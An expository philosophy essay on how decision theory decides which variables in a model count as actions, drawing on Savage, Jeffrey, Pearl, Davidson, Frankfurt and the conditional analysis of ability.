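# Defining actions without free will: which variables in a decision model count as actions

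## The problem of saying which variables are actions

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Philosophers, economists, statisticians and computer scientists use different versions of it, but they all begin by modelling a situation. The model consists of variables, which are things that can turn out in more than one way, such as tomorrow's weather, the price of a share, or whether someone takes an umbrella. The modeller then divides the variables into two groups. The values of an action variable are the agent's options, meaning the alternatives it chooses among. All other variables are outcome variables. The theory ranks the options, while the agent has only desires and credences (degrees of belief, given as probabilities) about everything else.

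In most examples it looks obvious which variables are actions. Taking the umbrella is an action and the rain is not, but it is harder to say why. The natural answers are that taking the umbrella is up to the agent, that she is free to leave it at home, or that she could have done otherwise. These phrases come from the debate about free will and raise its unsolved problems. Even the word "agent" is not a neutral starting point, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains it as an entity capable of deliberation and action. The question is whether anyone has a reductive definition of action, meaning one whose terms a reader could understand without already knowing what an action is.

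### Savage's omelette

The statistician Leonard Savage built the best-known version of decision theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) gives the example of a man who offers to finish making an omelette after his wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl and must either go into the omelette or go to waste.

| | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
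|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

The rows are acts, and the columns are states, which are descriptions of the world that leave out nothing relevant. The cells are consequences, which Savage defines as anything that may happen to the person. To rank the acts, the cook multiplies each consequence's utility (a number for how much he wants it) by his credence in the state that yields it, then adds the products in each row.

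Savage assigns no numbers to the outcomes, so the ones here are illustrative. A six-egg omelette is worth 6, a five-egg omelette 5, and the ruined bowl 0. Washing a saucer subtracts 0.2, and wasting a good egg subtracts 0.5. The cook is 90% confident that the egg is good. Breaking it into the bowl has an expected value of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4, breaking it into the saucer 0.9 × 5.8 + 0.1 × 4.8 = 5.7, and throwing it away 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.55. The saucer has the highest expected value, so he should use it.

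Suppose we swap the roles in the table, so that the condition of the egg is the choice and the cook's behaviour is uncertain, with a credence of, say, one third in each of the three things he might do. "Good" scores (6 + 5.8 + 4.5) / 3, or about 5.4, and "rotten" scores (0 + 4.8 + 5) / 3, or about 3.3, so the recommendation is to have the egg be good. The arithmetic is correct, but the recommendation is useless because the cook has no say in whether the egg is good. That fact is not in the utilities or the credences, so somebody has to supply it before the calculation starts.

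Savage formally defines an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state. "Break into bowl" is the function that assigns a six-egg omelette to "good" and no omelette to "rotten". The definition uses no free-will vocabulary, so it seems to suit a reductive account, but it counts far too many functions as acts. This is because Savage's main theorem, which recovers a person's credences and utilities from her preferences, requires her to rank every such function, including ones nobody could perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act that yields the same miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay critical of Savage's framework, gives an example in which the agent controls whether there is a nuclear attack by flipping a coin. To narrow all the functions down to the three rows of the table, Savage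 speaks of the acts "available" in a situation, but he doesn't define that word.

He also leaves open how much one act contains. If a rotten egg ruins the bowl, the cook must decide what to eat instead. Savage includes that decision in the original act, so "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" is a single act, chosen now. Taken to its limit, this would make a whole life one choice of policy, which he calls ridiculous. So in practice people choose a small world and decide within it. Savage admits that he cannot formulate criteria for choosing the small world, and adds that people have a lot of experience at it and mostly agree.

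That is a fair defence of his own project. He wanted a way to check preferences for consistency once the acts are given, so he can let the cook list them. But the defence doesn't explain what makes the list correct.

### Jeffrey's propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed the partition between acts and states. In his theory, which he published in 1965, the agent has credences and desires towards propositions, and an act is a proposition like any other. "It rains on Saturday" and "I go for a walk on Saturday" belong to the same collection. If p₁, p₂ and so on are mutually exclusive ways for a proposition p to be true, and between them cover all the ways, then the desirability of p is

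Des(p) = Σᵢ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p)

where P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of pᵢ given p. Rain, for instance, is as desirable as a weighted average of rain with a trip to the beach and rain without one.

Savage's agent has no credences about her own acts, because his framework doesn't assign probabilities to propositions such as "I choose act f". Jeffrey's theory avoids this awkwardness by letting the agent think about herself as part of the world. But its equation then yields a desirability for the rain as well as for the walk, and only the walk's is useful as advice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, acts differ from other propositions in this theory only in their content, because they are the ones the agent has the power to make true. Savage's formalism has a place for acts but no rule for what goes there, while Jeffrey's doesn't mark acts at all, so anyone who wants a recommendation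 from it has to say in ordinary English which propositions are acts.

### Two formulas for expected utility

Jeffrey's equation, applied to an option A, is the formula of evidential decision theory, which ranks an option by how good the outcome is expected to be, given the news that one takes it:

EUₑ(A) = Σᵢ Cr(Sᵢ | A) · U(A & Sᵢ)

Cr is the agent's credence, U is utility, and the Sᵢ are the states. Causal decision theory ranks an option by the expected value of what it would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* surveys several ways of writing this down. The philosopher David Lewis's version is

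EU꜀(A) = Σᵢ Cr(Kᵢ) · U(A & Kᵢ)

Each Kᵢ is a dependency hypothesis, a full specification of what the agent's present acts would and would not cause among the things he cares about. The credences in this formula are unconditional, so whatever an option merely indicates about the world gets no weight. The definition of Kᵢ itself uses the word "acts", so the causal theorist needs the division between actions and everything else twice, once to list the options and again to define the hypotheses he weighs them against.

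The evidential and causal formulas give opposite results in a medical case. In the 1950s tobacco companies promoted the idea that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by Wolfgang Schwarz, works through the decision of someone who believes this. She values smoking without cancer at 1, neither smoking nor cancer at 0, smoking with cancer at −9, and cancer without smoking at −10. Her credence in cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she does not. On the evidential formula, smoking scores 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and not smoking scores 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so she should not smoke. On the causal formula, there are two dependency hypotheses, that she will get cancer whatever she does and that she will avoid it whatever she does. If her credence in the first is c, smoking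 scores −9c + 1 × (1 − c) = 1 − 10c and not smoking scores −10c, so smoking is better by 1 whatever c is.

People disagree about which answer is right, but both sides agree, before calculating anything, that smoking is the action variable and that the gene and the cancer are outcome variables.

### Causal models and do(X = x)

Much of the recent work on this question uses causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that say how each depends on its direct causes, and one draws it as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The textbook chapter *Intervention* has a simple one with three variables. A student either studies or parties, she passes a test if and only if she studied, and she wins a prize if and only if she passed. Write 1 for studying, passing and winning, and 0 for the alternatives:

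TEST := BEHAVIOUR

PRIZE := TEST

The graph is a chain, BEHAVIOUR → TEST → PRIZE. BEHAVIOUR is exogenous, meaning it has no causes inside the model. TEST and PRIZE do have causes inside the model, so they are endogenous.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. To work out do(TEST = 1), we replace the equation for TEST with TEST = 1 and leave the other equations alone. PRIZE becomes 1, but BEHAVIOUR does not change, so a student who went to the party still wins the prize, perhaps because someone has tampered with the marks. In contrast, an observer who merely learns that TEST = 1 keeps every equation and can infer that the student studied.

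The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did the most to develop these models, puts the difference to work in decision theory. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, writes an agent's options as do(X = x) and scores them by

EU(x) = Σ_y Pₓ(y) · U(y)

where Pₓ(y) is the probability that outcome y would follow if the agent set X to x. Replace Pₓ(y) with the ordinary conditional probability P(y | x), Pearl warns, and people will fiddle with barometers to reduce the chance of storms. He thinks that causal models have settled what the right probability is. Suppose that he is right. The formula still takes the options as given, and his examples of options ("paint the wall red", "raise taxes") are things that everybody already recognises as something a person or a government might do.

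The notation does not show which variables are actions, since do(PRIZE = 1) is as well formed as do(BEHAVIOUR = 1). *Intervention* accepts all three settings as interventions on the model, but likens setting the prize directly to an act of God and says that only BEHAVIOUR is in the student's control. BEHAVIOUR is also the exogenous variable, but an example in the same chapter shows that this is not what makes it the action. A friend tosses a coin and the agent may bet a dollar on heads, so that OUTCOME := ACTION × WORLD, where ACTION is 1 for betting and 0 for not betting, and WORLD is 1 for heads and −1 for tails. Both variables on the right are exogenous and have the same arrows, but the agent chooses only ACTION.

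### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle that has cast the most doubt on the division. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a very reliable predictor forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. She knows all of this.

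| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theorists generally recommend taking both boxes and evidential decision theorists generally recommend taking one, but both camps usually treat what the player does when the boxes are in front of her as the action. A reliable forecast has to be based on something, though, and *Intervention* draws the player's character as a common cause of the forecast and her choice, with physiology as a cause of character. People do try to shape their characters, and to some extent their bodies, so one could ask whether the decision belongs further back in the graph, and the question can't be settled by looking at the payoffs.

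### How a definition of action can be circular

The simplest circular definition of action relies on the word "choose" or "free" without explaining it further. Savage does this when he explains that a decision is to be made when one of several acts "is to be chosen, or decided on". Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, also do this when they define a decision variable as one whose values correspond to possible actions among which the person can choose, and a chance variable as any other. They do so deliberately, because they want to build a theory of cause on the concept of choice, and a theory need not define the concepts it starts from.

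More often the circularity comes from a related term. *Decision Theory*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, describes acts as the aspects of the world that an agent "can directly control". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its treatment of the causal theory, requires that the agent be able to adopt any option immediately and at will. Savage uses "available". These terms are sometimes more informative than "choose", but they can also depend on it. When the cook's hand moves towards the saucer while his stomach digests last night's dinner, his body is doing both things. If he controls the hand and not the stomach because the hand moves when he chooses to move it, then "control" is defined in terms of "choose", and the definition is still circular.

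Using a word like "control" doesn't automatically make a definition of action circular, though. Engineers explain control through feedback, in which a device measures a quantity, compares it with a target, and pushes it back towards the target. This explanation doesn't involve choice, so someone who defines action by control in the engineer's sense avoids the circularity. But they then have to say whether a thermostat acts, since it controls the temperature of a room in exactly that sense.

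A circular definition is harder to spot when the circle runs through causation. Someone might define an action as an event that an agent's beliefs and desires cause in a certain way, which avoids the words "free" and "can". But some accounts explain causation through agency. Heckerman and Shachter give a clear example, in which the decision in a one-decision model is a cause of x if x can be different for different choices. If we use both definitions, we define action in terms of cause, which is itself defined in terms of choice.

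Pearl's approach does not define cause in terms of choice, but a complaint about it from Heckerman and Shachter shows how hard it is to separate the terms. Take a model of whether a person feels wealthy and whether she is happy, and suppose that someone gives her a large sum of stolen money and tells her that it is stolen. The gift is an intervention on wealth alone only if she does not care where money comes from. If she is more typical, knowing that the money is stolen also affects her happiness directly. One therefore has to know some causal facts already to recognise an intervention, so a definition of action that relies on interventions depends on its author's account of causation. The definition is circular only if that account mentions agents. A philosopher who thinks that causes would operate in a universe without agents avoids the circularity, although she still has to explain what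 causes are.

### What a proposal has to do

The first test of a definition of actions is therefore that it is not circular. This test is demanding because a definition can be circular indirectly, through the definitions of the terms it uses. Some uses of decision theory do not require a definition that passes. For example, an analyst who helps a firm choose between two factory sites can take the list of sites from the firm. The test matters more when people disagree about which actions are available, as they might in Newcomb's problem, or when it is unclear whether there is an agent at all, because a circular definition would presuppose the answer.

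A proposal must also classify the clear cases correctly. A person who weighs the bowl against the saucer and picks one has acted. A patient whose leg kicks when a doctor taps her knee has not acted, although the leg is hers and her own nerves moved it. A rock that rolls downhill has no options. Most people would say that a thermostat has none either, but it is the most instructive of the four cases because it responds to its surroundings, its responses serve something like a goal, and it would have switched the other way if the room had been warmer. An account based on any one of those features needs either a further condition that excludes thermostats or a reason why it is acceptable to include them.

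How an event feels to the agent will not settle these cases either. The philosopher Carl Ginet holds that each basic action has an "actish" quality, meaning that it seems to the agent as if she were directly making it happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* responds with a case that Ginet accepts as possible. If someone stimulated a person's brain and produced an event with exactly that feel, while the person had no relevant desire or intention, the event would hardly seem like something she did.

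Many cases fall between the clear ones, and proposals may differ about them without failing. For example, Savage thought that animals might be said to make decisions all the time, and he noted that his "person" could be a family, a corporation or a nation.

Finally, a deliberating agent has to be able to apply the definition. The cook needs his list of options before he decides, and he must make it from what he knows at the time. Suppose we defined an option as anything the complete physical state of his brain leaves open. That definition might work for a being with unlimited knowledge, but the cook could not use it. If his brain is deterministic, its state leaves exactly one option open, and he does not yet know which.

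That last difficulty is easy to confuse with the traditional problem of free will, which is mostly about responsibility: whether people control their conduct in the way that would make them deserve praise and blame. Incompatibilists hold that people act freely only if determinism is false. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in setting out their views, says that people commonly think even unfree action involves active control over what one does, and that free action involves an especially valuable variety of it. Decision theory needs only the control that unfree action also involves. A bank clerk with a gun at her head may bear no blame for opening the safe, but she still has a decision to make. The theory can rank opening the safe against refusing, and the size of the gunman's reward is still not one of her options.

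## Actions as events caused by the agent's own reasons

When the bank clerk opens the safe, her hand moves because she wants to stay alive and believes that opening it will keep her alive. When the doctor taps the patient's knee, the leg moves because of the tap, whatever the patient wants. The causal theory of action uses this difference to define an action as an event caused by the agent's own reasons. Versions of the theory appear in Descartes, Hobbes and Hume, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It is the classic attempt at a reductive definition of action, because one could apparently understand belief, desire and cause without knowing what an action is.

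### Davidson's definition

Donald Davidson gave the theory its modern form in the papers collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), which date from 1963 onwards. He takes a reason to be a pair of attitudes. The agent wants, values or feels bound to do things of a certain kind, and she believes that what she is doing is of that kind. Davidson argued that the reason an agent acts on causes her action. Many philosophers in 1963 denied that reasons were causes. They thought that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a pattern, as when we learn that a driver who raised his arm was signalling a turn. Davidson replied that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. For example, a driver who ought to signal might raise his arm to wave at a friend. The pattern doesn't distinguish him from a driver who raised his arm because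 he wanted to signal, and Davidson took this "because" to be causal.

People also do things they have no reason to do. Davidson compares three ways someone might spill coffee: on purpose, by emptying the cup in the belief that it holds tea, or because somebody jogs her hand. She acts in the first two cases but not in the third. In the tea case she did not intend to spill coffee, but she did intend to empty the cup, which was the same event. So Davidson counts an event as a person's action if she did it intentionally under at least one description. She did it intentionally if a belief and a desire that made it reasonable caused it in the right way.

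This definition correctly excludes the knee jerk and the rolling rock, since beliefs and desires cause neither of them. It also excludes the thermostat's behavior if the thermostat has no beliefs or desires, so anyone unsure about a particular machine needs a theory of belief before they can apply the definition.

### Basic actions

A decision theorist also wants to know where an action stops and its consequences start. The philosopher Arthur Danto proposed that some actions are basic, meaning that the agent does not do them by doing something else. A man moves a stone by pushing it with his hand, but he does not move his hand by doing something else. Danto thought that moving the hand and moving the stone were two actions, and that the first caused the second.

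Davidson agreed that some actions are basic, but he denied that doing something by means of a basic action is a second action. Suppose that a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do. "She moved her hand" and "she killed the king" therefore describe the same event, and the second description mentions one of its effects, the king's death. "We never do more than move our bodies," Davidson writes, though he counts standing still and mental acts such as deciding as movements for this purpose.

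If Davidson is right, bodily movements are the action variables and their effects are outcome variables. This clearly separates the cook's actions from their outcomes in Savage's example, but the labels in Savage's table mix the two. "Break into bowl" describes a movement by where the egg ends up, so if the cook's hand slips, he will have done something else. Davidson points out that people often know their movements only through the effects. Someone tying her shoelaces moves her fingers in whatever way it takes to tie them, and could not describe the movement otherwise.

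### The climber

Davidson's own example shows why he needed the words "in the right way". A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. This unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief give him a reason to let go and cause his grip to loosen, but he never chooses to let go and does not do it intentionally.

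Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Some chains deviate only after the agent has acted. In an example of Daniel Bennett's, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired the gun intentionally, and many philosophers think they can explain why the killing was not intentional by saying that events did not follow his plan. Keil doubts this explanation in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, because events always depart a little from an agent's plan and most departures do not matter. The climber is a harder case because he did nothing intentionally under any description.

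Adding an intention between the desire and the movement does not solve the problem. As Keil notes, the climber could form the intention to let go and then become so nervous that he loses control of his hands. Alvin Goldman suggested that neuroscientists should work out how wants and beliefs normally produce movements. Keil replies that "normal" is not a physical property. A drug's effects differ from its side effects only in that people want the effects, and the laws of physiology apply equally to a trembling hand and a steady one. Hu (2020), in *Reasons-Responsiveness, Action and Control*, adds that even if one neural process accompanied every action, we would still have to explain why that process amounts to acting.

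The reasons must cause the movement in the way they do when somebody acts on them, and the agent must be in control of the process, but a definition that includes either condition is circular because it uses the idea it was supposed to explain. Davidson originally believed that a non-circular account of "the right way" was possible, but by 1973 he despaired of finding one. He kept the theory because he thought it explained action without adding mysterious acts of will to the world. That may be a good reason to believe that actions are nothing more than events with mental causes, but it doesn't provide a test for telling which events are actions.

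### Sensitivity to the content of the reasons

Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop were more hopeful. In Hu's account of their view, the movement must be sensitive to the content of the agent's mental states, so that if he had intended something slightly different, his body would have moved in a correspondingly different way. A man reaching for a bottle meets this condition, since his arm would have moved later or further to the left if he had intended that. The climber does not. If he had wanted to open his hand slowly, his nerves would have loosened it just as they did. (Whether behaviour would change if its effects changed is a separate test.)

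Peacocke himself raised a difficult case, in which a neuroscientist reads a man's intentions, blocks their normal route to his muscles, and stimulates his brain to produce exactly the movements he intended. The movements are perfectly sensitive to the man's intentions, but he does not seem to be the one acting. Peacocke therefore ruled out causal chains that pass through another agent. Bishop thought this ruled out too much, because a man with an artificial nervous system still acts if a passer-by resolders a broken wire just as the man tries to move. Bishop instead required that any feedback about the movement return to the agent's own control system, as information about a room's temperature returns to its thermostat.

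Critics found counterexamples in both directions. If the neuroscientist let the man's brain have the feedback too, it would still be unclear whether the man was acting. Conversely, some actions are not very sensitive. A baseball pitcher may intend to throw at 70 miles an hour, and succeed, without being skilful enough to throw at 69 or 71. Lilian O'Brien imagines Maria, whose job is to release balloons at an Olympic ceremony. In rehearsal, Maria finds that intending to let go makes her so nervous that her hand opens, and she learns to rely on her nervousness to release the balloons.

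Hu concludes that we should not expect necessary and sufficient conditions, because control comes in degrees. This is a reasonable defence in the pitcher case, since "bald" has no sharp boundary either and we can still explain what baldness is without circularity. It is less convincing in the neuroscientist case, where the movements track the man's intentions as closely as we could require and the doubt is about who is in control.

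### Frankfurt's guidance

Harry Frankfurt rejected causal theories of action in "The Problem of Action" (1978). He argued that a movement is an action if the person is guiding it while it happens, whatever its earlier causes were. A person can guide something without intervening. A driver who is content with the car's speed and direction as it coasts downhill may never touch the controls, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready to correct it. The climber does not act when his hand opens, because he is not guiding it. Frankfurt can reach this conclusion without examining how the climber's thoughts led to the movement.

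The account extends to creatures that have no reasons in Davidson's sense. A spider guides its legs when it walks, but not when a boy pulls them with strings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the spider's walking as purposeful activity, which it ranks below intentional action.

Frankfurt's account would be reductive if guidance were only feedback and correction, but he required more than that. A person's pupils adjust to light through feedback, and he did not count this as something she does, because the pupils are guided by a mechanism within her rather than by her. To apply his definition, one must therefore know which mechanisms in a body count as the person, and feedback alone does not settle that.

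### The disappearing agent

David Velleman and Jennifer Hornsby argue that the causal theory leaves out the agent. On that theory, a desire and a belief cause an intention, the intention causes a movement, and the person is just the place where this happens. Velleman describes a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement, finds himself answering more and more sharply, and parts from him in anger. The man later realises that his grievances had already hardened into a resolution to end the friendship. His attitudes caused his remarks, but it seems to him that they did so without his participation.

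One response is to find a mental state that can stand in for the agent. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* discusses the views of Frankfurt, Michael Bratman and Velleman as the current approaches of this kind. Frankfurt appeals to the desires that a person identifies with, Bratman to her long-term plans, and Velleman to her desire to act for reasons. Hornsby thinks that no such addition can work, because a description of events inside a person never includes her doing anything. A causal theorist can reply that a person also digests her dinner, and that an account of digestion can be complete while covering only her stomach and its enzymes. So they disagree partly about whether acting is like digesting in this respect. Decision theorists may not need to settle this. Velleman's man could have kept his voice down, and a decision theorist would list that as an option however alienated he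 felt from his anger.

Roderick Chisholm's alternative was agent causation, in which the person herself, and not an event within her, causes the action. Davidson raised a dilemma for this view. Suppose a woman moves her finger, which is a basic action. If her causing the movement is a further event, it is either another action, so moving the finger was not basic, or something she does not do, which is more obscure than action itself. If it is not a further event, "she caused her action" adds nothing to "it was her action". Chisholm could consistently accept this second result and treat agency as indefinable, but his view would then not help someone who does not already know which things are agents.

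Andersen, in *Causal Modeling and the Efficacy of Action*, rejects the reduction for a different reason. Someone baking bread kneads the dough and later puts it in the oven. Andersen argues that the kneading does not cause the baking, and that the two are connected as stages of one larger action. A causal theorist can answer that the baker's intention to make bread causes both stages. Andersen allows modellers to draw the connection as if it were causal, because this improves their predictions, but holds that the arrows then leave out how the stages make sense as parts of the larger action.

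### Two formal successors

*When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019) tries to make the idea of an inner source of action precise without relying on beliefs and desires. The study simulated agents with brains of up to eight on-off nodes (two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes). Each agent moved left or right along the bottom of a grid to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. In the baseline task, it used two sensors to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid those of size 3. One harder task removed a sensor. The other kept both sensors but required the agent to catch sizes 1 and 4 and avoid sizes 2 and 3. For each task, 50 populations of 100 agents evolved over 30,000 generations.

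They then searched the time step before each motor state for its cause. The cause was roughly the set of nodes whose earlier state was more probable, given the motor state, when the set was treated as a whole than when it was treated part by part. The logarithm of the ratio between those two probabilities gave the strength of the cause. They repeated the search for the causes of the causes, going back up to 15 steps or until only sensors remained.

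In both harder tasks, the chains of causes were longer and more complex than in the baseline task. Hidden nodes accounted for a larger share of the causes in the one-sensor agents, which had to use memory to make up for the missing sensor. Only 11 of the 50 one-sensor populations reached 80% success, and the main comparisons use those. The hidden nodes' share did not rise in the two-sensor version, where sensors and hidden nodes both contributed more along the chain. The same movement by the same agent could have different causes at different moments.

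The method can measure to what extent a single movement was caused from within the agent, without referring to free will. But the researchers treated every motor state as an action from the start, including standing still. They also acknowledge that they fixed the agent's boundary in advance, and suggest that similar causal measures might one day locate it. Even with the boundary fixed, an internal cause would not be enough to make a movement an action, since a heartbeat has an internal cause too.

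Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, ask how a system could start an act itself instead of passing on a push from outside. They describe the system at two levels. The lower level consists of physical quantities x, such as neural states and the strengths of connections. The upper level contains functions that x completely determines, such as two neural networks X and Y. Because X and Y cannot change unless x does, they have no influence of their own. So the proposal adds a string of symbols, c, that specifies an equation for the functions to satisfy, such as XY = YX, which means that the order of applying the two networks makes no difference. The system measures its error, ε, and adjusts x to reduce it. If v, d and w stand for the remaining quantities, the two laws are

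xₜ₊₁, vₜ₊₁, dₜ₊₁ = p(xₜ, vₜ, ε(cₜ)(dₜ))

c_T+1, w_T+1 = P(c_T, w_T)

The lower-level quantities x do not appear in the law for c. When P changes the equation, a new error appears and the body moves to remove it. Without P, the equation would never change, and one could predict x without mentioning the upper level. Ohmura and colleagues identify P with the "I" that initiates an act. In their scheme, P's changes to beliefs and desires correspond to agent causation, and the physical adjustments that follow correspond to Davidson's causation by mental events.

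This is more informative than Chisholm's view, because P is a rule that someone could write down. It is less clear that P should be called "I". Ohmura and colleagues say that the system can be built physically, so the symbols must be stored physically. A modeller who counted that storage as part of the lower level would find only one level of law. The equations also barely restrict P. A timer that switched a machine from one equation to another would initiate acts in this sense, but most people would say that neither the timer nor the machine had any options.

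### The options that the agent does not take

Even with a non-circular account of "the right way", the theory could classify only events that occur. Savage's cook breaks the egg into the saucer, and the theory correctly classifies this as an action because his wish for an omelette and his worry about the egg caused it. A decision theorist also needs the other two rows of the table, breaking the egg into the bowl and throwing it away. The cook does neither, so there are no such events for the theory to classify. He also cannot use the theory while he is deciding, because his reasons have not yet caused anything.

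Davidson came close to filling this gap when he tried to define what a person can do. G. E. Moore had suggested that a person can do something if he would do it if he chose, but this raises the question of whether he can choose. Davidson replaced the choice with attitudes, proposing that a person can do x intentionally if he would do x given beliefs and desires that made x reasonable. Coming to have a desire is not normally something one does, so the question of whether he can do it does not arise. The analysis also seems to identify the cook's actions correctly. It counts throwing the egg away, since he would do that if he wanted to be rid of the egg, but not the egg's being good, since no desire of his would make it good.

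The climber is a counterexample here too, because his desire to be rid of his partner caused his hand to open, but he did not let go intentionally. Davidson considered his search for a definition a failure, though he still believed that the ability to act is a causal power. A person can also do very many things in this broad sense, and Davidson accepts that anyone could make a million dollars on the stock market, if only they knew how. He offers a narrower sense that holds the person's beliefs fixed, which suits decision theory better.

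An agent may also act without having ordinary alternatives. In an example Frankfurt published in 1969, a man does something for his own reasons while someone else stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Davidson says that whether the man does it intentionally still depends on him. Di Nucci argues that the example conflicts with Frankfurt's later view of action as guidance, because if the other person took over, the man would not be guiding the movement, and it would not be his action. On either view, the alternative to his action is something that happens to him, so a theory that ranks actions cannot rank it as one of his options.

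Even in the cook's case, Davidson's test varies the agent's desires, which decision theory holds fixed. The utilities in the table represent what the cook actually wants, and given those desires, he uses the saucer. The test shows that he would throw the egg away if he wanted something else, but he needs to know whether he can throw it away with his actual desires.

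## Actions as what the agent can do at will

Decision theorists usually list as options whatever the agent could do if he wanted to, then calculate which one he should choose. Savage's table for the cook, for example, includes throwing the egg away, even though the cook does not want to.

Jeffrey defines an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, quotes this definition alongside a stricter one that Lewis published in 1981. Lewis starts from a partition, which is a set of mutually exclusive propositions that together cover every possibility. A partition lists the agent's options if he can make any one of its members true at will, but cannot make anything more detailed true at will. For example, if a cook can choose which hand to use, "he breaks the egg into the saucer" is not detailed enough to be an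 option, because he can also make it true that he breaks it there with his left hand.

Both definitions depend on free-will vocabulary. Jeffrey uses "power" and "if he pleases", and Lewis uses "can", "at will" and "control". Schwarz (2020) points out in *Objects of Choice* that Lewis does not explain what it is to make a proposition true at will, or why the propositions an agent can make true at will should form a partition.

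### The conditional analysis

The standard way to define "can" without free-will vocabulary is the conditional analysis of ability:

S can do A if and only if S would do A if S chose to do A.

Some versions use "tried" or "decided" instead of "chose". Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace the idea from David Hume in 1748 through G. E. Moore to Alfred Ayer in 1954. Its defenders wanted to show that a person could have done otherwise even if determinism is true, but a decision theorist can use it without taking a side on that claim.

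The analysis replaces "can" with the kind of conditional we use when we say that a match would light if struck or that a sugar lump would dissolve if put in water. Like Davidson's later version, it correctly identifies the cook's options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) says that even someone who rejects the analysis has to explain why it comes so close to the truth.

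One objection to this analysis is that it denies people abilities they have. A good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, so it is false that she would have made it if she had tried, yet she surely has the ability to make putts like that. A defender can reply by distinguishing general from specific ability. A trained tennis player has the general ability to serve even when she is miles from a court, but she has the specific ability only when she is at the service line with a racquet and a ball. The analysis is about specific ability, which is also the kind needed for decision theory. It seems acceptable to say that the golfer's option was to hit the ball towards the hole, and that the ball going in was an outcome.

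### Lehrer's counterexample

The philosopher Keith Lehrer published a more damaging objection in 1968. Someone offers a man a bowl of sweets, some of which are small, round and red. He has a pathological aversion to the red ones, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but the aversion prevents him from choosing to, so he cannot touch one. The conditional is therefore true of him even though he lacks the ability. *Ability and Volitional Incapacity* (Southwood and Gilabert, 2016) discusses this case and one of Susan Wolf's, in which a woman attacked on a dark street would scream if she chose to, but is too frightened even to consider it.

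The obvious repair, adding that S can also choose to do A, leads to a regress because it puts "can" back into the definition. Under the same analysis, S can choose to do A if she can choose to choose it and would choose it if she chose to. The "can" in "can choose to choose it" then needs the same analysis, and so on without end.

Southwood and Gilabert, who credit the regress to Roderick Chisholm, say that being "incapable" of a choice therefore should not mean being unable to make it. They suggest it might mean being robustly disposed not to make it. This would stop the regress, but most people are also robustly disposed not to choose to put a hand in a fire, and we would normally say that they could do it and have an excellent reason not to. The definition has to distinguish the phobia from a good reason, and it cannot do this by adding that the man with the phobia can't help it, because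 that again appeals to what he is able to do.

Kadri Vihvelin denies that these cases are counterexamples. She holds that Wolf's victim is able to scream, since she knows how to and does not have laryngitis, but is unable to bring herself to do it. Southwood and Gilabert reply that this depends on what "bring herself to" means. If it means acting on a choice reached by deliberation, fear could block the deliberation and still leave her able to scream spontaneously. But the conditional analysis would then have to be about deliberate choices too, and it would give the wrong result in other cases. For example, someone may be able to catch a cricket ball that a prankster throws at her as she comes through the door, even though she would miss it if she stopped to deliberate. If "bring herself to" instead refers to the kind of choice that every action involves, a woman who cannot make that choice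 has no way of screaming at all, and it is hard to see in what sense she is still able to scream.

Other repairs have similar problems. Davidson's version replaces the choice with beliefs and desires, but the phobia stops Lehrer's man from having the desire, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a person can do A if there is some "practically available" action such that, if she tries to do it, she does A. They do not define "practically available", so their proposal doesn't explain why taking a red sweet is available to most people and not to Lehrer's man. Some philosophers treat abilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass, which remains fragile even when packaging would stop it from breaking. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that this approach has some of the same problems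 as the conditional analysis.

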